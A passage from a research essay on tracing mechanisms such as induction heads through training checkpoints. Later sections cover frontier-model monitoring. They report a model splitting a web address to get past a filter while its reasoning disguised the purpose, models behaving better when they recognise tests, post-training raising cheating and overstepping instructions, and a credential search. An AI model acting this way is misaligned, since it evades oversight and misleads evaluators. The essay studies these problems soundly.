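|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 0.97 | 1.00 |
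| Provo | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Natural Stories | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MECO | −0.07 | 0.15 |

All eight correlations come from the same six training runs: three GPT-2-style models with batches of 4, 16 and 64 sequences, and Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Comparing the four collections shows whether the result depends on who was reading and what they read. But the collections are not four independent tests of whether the peak follows the heads, because they all use the same dates for the heads.

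Treating the six runs as independent may also overstate the evidence, since the three Pythia models share a batch size, a schedule and an order of text. With six independent runs, a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. If the Pythia models count as one run, leaving four, it has to reach 0.95, and only three of the eight correlations do.

Aoyama and Wilcox treat MECO as an exception. Other researchers had found errors in it, including misaligned and repeated words, and the corrected version may contain more. Such errors could explain the result, but nobody has shown that they do, so the MECO result should count as a failed replication for now.

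### How batch size alone can produce a high correlation

Suppose a researcher trains three models at each of three batch sizes. A larger batch delays both the structure and the ability, measured in tokens, but neither has any effect on the other. The onsets, in millions of tokens, might be:

| Batch size | Run | Structure | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 90 | 105 |
| Small | 2 | 100 | 90 |
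| Small | 3 | 110 | 105 |
| Medium | 4 | 180 | 210 |
| Medium | 5 | 200 | 180 |
| Medium | 6 | 220 | 210 |
| Large | 7 | 360 | 420 |
| Large | 8 | 400 | 360 |
| Large | 9 | 440 | 420 |

The correlation across all nine runs is 0.97, but within each batch size it is exactly zero. At a given batch size, the ability appears no later in the run where the structure formed last than in the run where it formed first. Nearly all of the overall correlation comes from differences between batch sizes.

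Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only runs with the same settings. They can also divide each onset by the average onset for its batch size and then correlate the results across all nine runs, which again gives zero. If the structure caused the ability, runs in which the structure appeared late would tend to show the ability late too, even at the same batch size.

The six runs in the reading-time study don't allow this comparison, because each GPT-2-style model has a different batch size and the Pythia models differ in size. One result does go beyond correlation. On three of the four collections, the heads specialised and the match with reading times peaked at about the same number of tokens, which a shared dependence on batch size would not guarantee. But if both events respond to batch size in the same way, a coincidence in timing at one batch size will recur at all the others,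 so the repeats would not be independent evidence.

Comparing runs with equal settings is also difficult, because their onsets may hardly differ. Aoyama's later study of induction heads, which produced the formula for predicting their onset, found little variation between seeds. With three seeds, even a real link would need a correlation of 0.997 to be significant, and with ten it would need 0.63. PolyPythias has ten runs at each size, but all ten onsets could easily fall between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. It is more useful for studying later abilities whose timing varies more.

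### Testing whether the heads caused the decline

Aoyama and Wilcox recognised that their correlations could not establish a cause, and their simplest models provided some evidence against induction heads as the cause. A one-layer model cannot form induction heads, yet its match with human readers also peaked and declined. A model with no attention layers showed no decline. The decline therefore does not require induction heads, though it may require attention.

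Aoyama and Wilcox also removed attention heads one at a time from partly trained models. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, removing a head improved the match with the Dundee data more if the head had a high induction score, with a correlation of 0.70 across 48 heads. On the other three collections, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.16, and in the GPT-2-style models it was more often negative. They report that none of their 200 correlations survives a correction for multiple tests. That is hard to reconcile with the Dundee result, since a correlation of 0.70 across 48 heads would normally survive easily. Even if the Dundee correlation is real, it is poor support for a general claim because the effect disappears or reverses in other data.

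Finally, they suppressed the heads while training two-layer models on 10 billion tokens. They penalized either attention between grammatically linked words or the attention pattern typical of induction, each at two strengths. The penalty on grammatical attention tended to improve the match at the end of training on all four collections. The penalty on induction had mixed effects. It worsened the final match on MECO at both strengths and on Natural Stories at the weaker one. In many cases, suppression reduced the decline without eliminating it.

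On every collection, the onset of induction heads tracked the peak more closely than the onset of grammatical heads did. This suggested that suppressing induction heads would help more than suppressing grammatical heads, but it helped less.

However, the test of induction heads may have been incomplete. Aoyama and Wilcox applied that penalty to repeated random sequences, and Şahin and colleagues later found that a model can learn to avoid the pattern on such sequences while still using it in ordinary text. But the penalised models also gained less from context, so the penalty had some wider effect.

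### How much confidence a repeated association deserves

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers can be confident in the link between a mechanism and a behaviour once they have confirmed it throughout training and across different settings. Induction heads are their main example. The claim is reasonable if "link" means some connection, but too strong if "link" means that the mechanism produces the behaviour, because a common cause inside the network could create the same association in every setting.

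Yin and Steinhardt's study of few-shot learning illustrates the risk. The timing suggested induction heads, the weaker candidate, in seven sizes of Pythia, so agreement across sizes would have made them look more convincing.

Induction heads do not clearly meet the "throughout training" condition either. Besides the evidence that models rely less on them for memorised tasks, Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training. They acknowledge that these findings complicate the link. The findings support a link that changes over the course of training.

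Their argument is stronger if "different settings" includes interventions, such as the experiment they cite by Chen and colleagues on grammatical attention. One experiment of that kind is better evidence about cause than many more runs with the same settings.

The claim also has to describe the mechanism at a level of detail that can recur across runs. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which the overall mechanism stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the individual components changed. Repeated runs can support the claim that transformers of a certain kind form induction heads, but not a claim about the fifth head in the third layer, because nothing makes that head do the same job in another run.

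A behaviour can repeat too widely to support a particular mechanism. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two datasets. As training went on, every model's predictions came to follow the frequencies of longer and longer phrases. The models included Mamba and RWKV, recurrent designs that lack a transformer's attention heads. Attention heads may still produce this behaviour in transformers, but they can't be necessary for it. Its regular course probably depends more on the text and the training objective than on any one structure.

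A researcher with enough compute for 12 small runs should train every combination of two datasets, two warmup lengths and three seeds, rather than 12 model sizes on one ordering of text. If each seed also changes the order of the text, an association that holds in every run would be hard to attribute to chance, to one batch or dataset, or to the warmup length.

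## Applying the evidence to frontier models without published checkpoints

Researchers ran all of these experiments on models whose checkpoints they could download or whose training they could afford. They can do neither for the strongest AI models, so claims about how those models' mechanisms developed have to rest on results from smaller models or on what developers report about their own checkpoints.

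### What developers release

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and reveals little about their training. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Anthropic describes the pretraining data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "large, diverse datasets".

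Anthropic saves checkpoints at various points in training, but most of its published results come from the final one. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their flagship models private.

Chinese developers publish the weights of many strong models, but usually only from the end of a training stage. The releases of DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July 2025) each included one set of weights from after pretraining and another from after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Neither included checkpoints from within pretraining. DeepSeek had earlier published intermediate checkpoints of its 7- and 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek LLM models, and said it did so to support research. Practice can change between releases, so a new model's repository is worth checking.

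Where Anthropic describes its snapshots, it gives no reason for keeping them private, so any explanation is a guess:

- **Cost** is an unlikely reason, since a company that can train such a model can easily afford the storage.
- **Security** is plausible for closed models. A checkpoint from late in pretraining would have many of the final model's abilities and none of its safety training. It explains less for developers who have already published the weights from the end of pretraining.
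- **Competition** could apply to both. Checkpoints would show rivals how quickly a model learned and where its data changed, and rivals could resume training from a point before the learning rate fell.

### How far the open suites are from the frontier

Among models whose size is public, frontier models don't necessarily take more pretraining compute than models with published checkpoints. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The largest Apertus model, which has intermediate checkpoints, uses all of its 70 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so Apertus took about twice as much pretraining compute as Kimi K2.

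However, most research on induction heads has used much smaller models. By the same estimate, training Kimi K2 took about 140 times as much compute as training Pythia-12B. Nobody outside Anthropic can make this calculation for Claude, because the company publishes neither number.

Frontier models are far more capable than Pythia. Pythia-12B can barely do school mathematics. In one test of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model then split the web address into fragments to get past the filter, while its visible reasoning presented this as a check on whether the network was reachable. Pythia never develops such behaviour, so its checkpoints can't show how it arises.

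Pythia's training also ended with pretraining. Frontier developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a mechanism forms or changes at this stage, a suite of pretraining checkpoints would not show that.

### The argument from small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues had to deal with a smaller version of this gap, because their best evidence came from models with at most six layers and their largest model had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Their Argument 6 extends the conclusion from small models to large ones, and they label the evidence for it "analogy". Applied to a frontier model, the argument needs four premises:

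1. Induction heads produce most in-context learning in small models.
2. Small and large models look alike on the available measurements.
3. If the mechanism changed with size, those measurements would show it.
4. What holds up to 13 billion parameters also holds for frontier models.

The first premise is well supported for small attention-only models and the loss-based score. The evidence is much weaker for few-shot learning, which persisted in the Hapax models even though their training did little to reward copying.

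The second is mostly true. Every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied went through the phase change, gained about the same amount from context and formed induction heads. But their models with more than 16 layers differ in having a few heads that attend to the token an induction head would copy, yet make that token less likely. The purpose of these heads is unknown.

The third premise is the weakest. Olsson and colleagues ask where any change in the mechanism with model size occurs and why none of their measurements show it. Their own results suggest that the in-context learning score could miss such a change. Large models predict better than small ones at every position in a text, but most of this advantage arises within the first ten tokens, and the score compares only the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The same score in two models is therefore poor evidence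 that they use context in the same way.

Yin and Steinhardt found that in the larger models, but not in the smallest, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

Olsson and colleagues suggest one way this premise could fail. A larger model has more attention heads (1,600 in their 13-billion-parameter model, 72 in their six-layer models), so it has room for mechanisms that don't fit in a small one. If heads that combine layers in other ways also form during the phase change, they could together contribute more than induction heads above some model size, and the phase change would look much the same.

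The fourth premise goes beyond what they measured. Overall loss is predictable from smaller models, but Barez and colleagues point out that individual abilities can appear abruptly and break the trend. They cite a method by Snell and colleagues that fine-tunes small models on a task and measures how much earlier the ability appears. It can predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This is useful, but Kimi K2 was trained with 140 times as much compute as Pythia-12B.

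Some claims therefore extend to frontier models better than others. A frontier transformer probably forms induction heads early in pretraining, because models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters all did, and Aoyama and colleagues found that size had no significant effect on the onset. It is much less certain that those heads produce most of its in-context learning. Argument 6 offers no support for claims about abilities that first appear during reinforcement learning.

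### What Anthropic reports from its own snapshots

In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compared the internals of an early post-training snapshot with those of the final model. During safety tests, the final model was more likely than the snapshot to write that it seemed to be in a test, and it took fewer harmful or unauthorised actions. If the model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the tests could underestimate how often it would misbehave in real use.

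To look for an internal counterpart, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then measured which features had become more active between the snapshots. On several tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested cannot explain the increase there.

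The same lists contain features for JavaScript code, word fragments and the colons in data files. Anthropic followed up the features that seemed relevant, which is a sensible way to find candidates. But many features grew over the same period, so growth alone is weak evidence that a feature affected behaviour. Anthropic had also trained the model on scenarios very similar to one of the test sets, and that training could have strengthened the features that seemed relevant and separately reduced misbehaviour.

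Anthropic therefore intervened on the finished model. It chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity that might represent being in a test or an unreal situation. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. Anthropic then suppressed each direction at every token.

On 100 invented scenarios, the unaltered model mentioned being tested over 80% of the time and never took a harmful action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of harmful actions, to at most 8–9%, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Steering the model along ten random features reduced the mentions less and produced no harmful actions.

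This is good evidence that the final model's behaviour depends partly on some of these directions, but the effect varied between tests. Suppression produced harmful actions in at most a few of 50 trials in a test of research sabotage, and in none in a test of financial crime. Anthropic chose the strength of the suppression by hand, to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. The random features were suppressed at the same strength as the other ten features, but not necessarily as the four directions from prompt pairs, so they are a fair control only for the ten features.

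Anthropic then repeated the experiment on the earlier snapshot, where suppression caused more harmful actions, in some cases more than Claude Sonnet 4 took. Anthropic concludes that the model had also improved in ways unrelated to recognising tests. That is plausible, but the comparison was uneven because suppression nearly always eliminated mentions of testing in the earlier snapshot and often left some in the final model. The final model may have behaved better partly because it could still recognise the tests.

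#### When a feature's effect changes during training

Comparing features across two snapshots assumes that a feature means the same thing in both. Barez and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint can work poorly on another, and that drifting features can look like real differences. Anthropic checked that its autoencoder reconstructed the activity of other snapshots about equally well. This shows that the features still describe the activity, but not that they still have the same effect on behaviour.

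In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the model at the end of pretraining with the model after post-training. It took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the harmful action, and had both models continue them. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions had increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased slightly. Because all the transcripts came from failures of the post-trained model, the method could overstate that model's rates of misbehavior relative to the pretrained model's.

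Anthropic then tried to trace these changes to individual features and mostly failed. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. Researchers also found no clear relationship between what a feature did when they amplified it and how much its activity had changed. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases worked better and turned up examples that had directly reinforced the unwanted behaviour.

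Rising activity in a feature can be hard to interpret. For example, one feature was active on unsafe or risky code. In a transcript where an earlier version of the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials, suppressing this feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. If the feature had become more active during training, a researcher could not have told from that increase whether to expect more credential searches or fewer.

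#### Monitoring throughout post-training

Anthropic came closer to a continuous record with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect signs that the model was being dishonest, cheating or recognising a test. It ran them on every transcript for most of post-training and sometimes fixed training problems that the probes revealed. It never trained the model directly to lower the probe scores. Doing so could have hidden the behaviour without removing it, as when Şahin and colleagues' models learned to avoid a penalised attention pattern while still copying.

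Anthropic mainly describes individual transcripts from this monitoring, which can't show when a behavior began. It examined many of them with a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short text descriptions. Anthropic cautions that the tool can invent details, and that a description shows what the model associates with its situation, not that the model is reasoning about it or acting on it. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1 with this tool used activity from a single early snapshot, so it could not show change over time.

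Other checks on snapshots cover only behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a search for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 test transcripts from several versions of the model, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

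Outsiders cannot repeat any of these analyses because they don't have the snapshots, the autoencoders or the training data. They can't check how Anthropic chose which snapshots to compare. They also can't compare a change inside the model with the training schedule, which is the first step in ruling out the schedule as the cause.

### Substitutes for the missing checkpoints

The table shows how far each substitute can test the five premises of the argument from timing:

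| Substitute | The onsets coincide | The match is not chance | No outside cause | No other internal cause | The structure still does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing base and post-trained weights | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by outsiders | Only for changes during fine-tuning | Yes, with repeated runs | Yes, by varying the schedule | Partly, by blocking the structure | Yes, in the fine-tuned model |
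| A small replica | In the replica | Yes, with repeated runs | Yes, by varying the schedule | Partly, by blocking the structure | In the replica |
| Access to the developer's snapshots | Yes, if they are close enough together | Rarely, with a single run | Partly, if the developer shares the schedule | Only if the developer repeats part of the training | Yes |

Comparing base and post-trained weights is the easiest option for an open-weight model such as Kimi K2. A researcher can remove the same attention heads from both versions and test whether an ability depends on them before and after post-training. But the comparison can't show the order in which post-training changes occurred, or how structures formed during pretraining.

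Fine-tuning published weights gives the researcher much more control. They can save a checkpoint at every step, vary the learning rate, repeat the run and block a structure. Barez and colleagues cite work in which features associated with particular personas predicted whether fine-tuning would make a model misbehave broadly. But a structure that forms during the researcher's own short fine-tuning run on one task may not have formed in the same way, or at all, during the developer's much longer post-training.

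Researchers can run every test on small replicas, but applying the results to a larger model requires an argument like Argument 6. An outsider also can't build a faithful replica of Claude without knowing its architecture or training data. Even when both are public, a small model may not show what a large model's own checkpoints would. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which checkpoints from partway through a run were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the finished model would memorise.

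Cost limits the size of a controlled replica. Barez and colleagues call an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues a notable exception to the lack of controlled data experiments at realistic scales. O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters on the data, and showed that filtering could remove knowledge related to biological hazards. By the same rough estimate as before, each run used about as much compute as training Pythia-12B, which is less than 1% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.

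Access to the real snapshots would fill the largest gap. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators test different versions of a model, including versions with and without training to avoid harmful responses. Research on mechanisms would need more access than this, but the weights would not have to leave the company. An outside researcher could write the measurement code and fix the onset rules in advance. The developer could then run the code on every snapshot in an agreed range and return the scores and the dates of all changes to the training settings.

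Anthropic could start by publishing the average scores of its existing probes on a fixed set of transcripts throughout post-training. Outsiders could then see whether a rise in one score came before a change in behaviour or coincided with a change in the training data. To test whether the score and the behaviour changed because of a common cause, Anthropic would have to repeat part of the training with the suspected structure blocked. If the change came late in post-training, it could fork the run shortly beforehand, which would take far less compute than training a new model.
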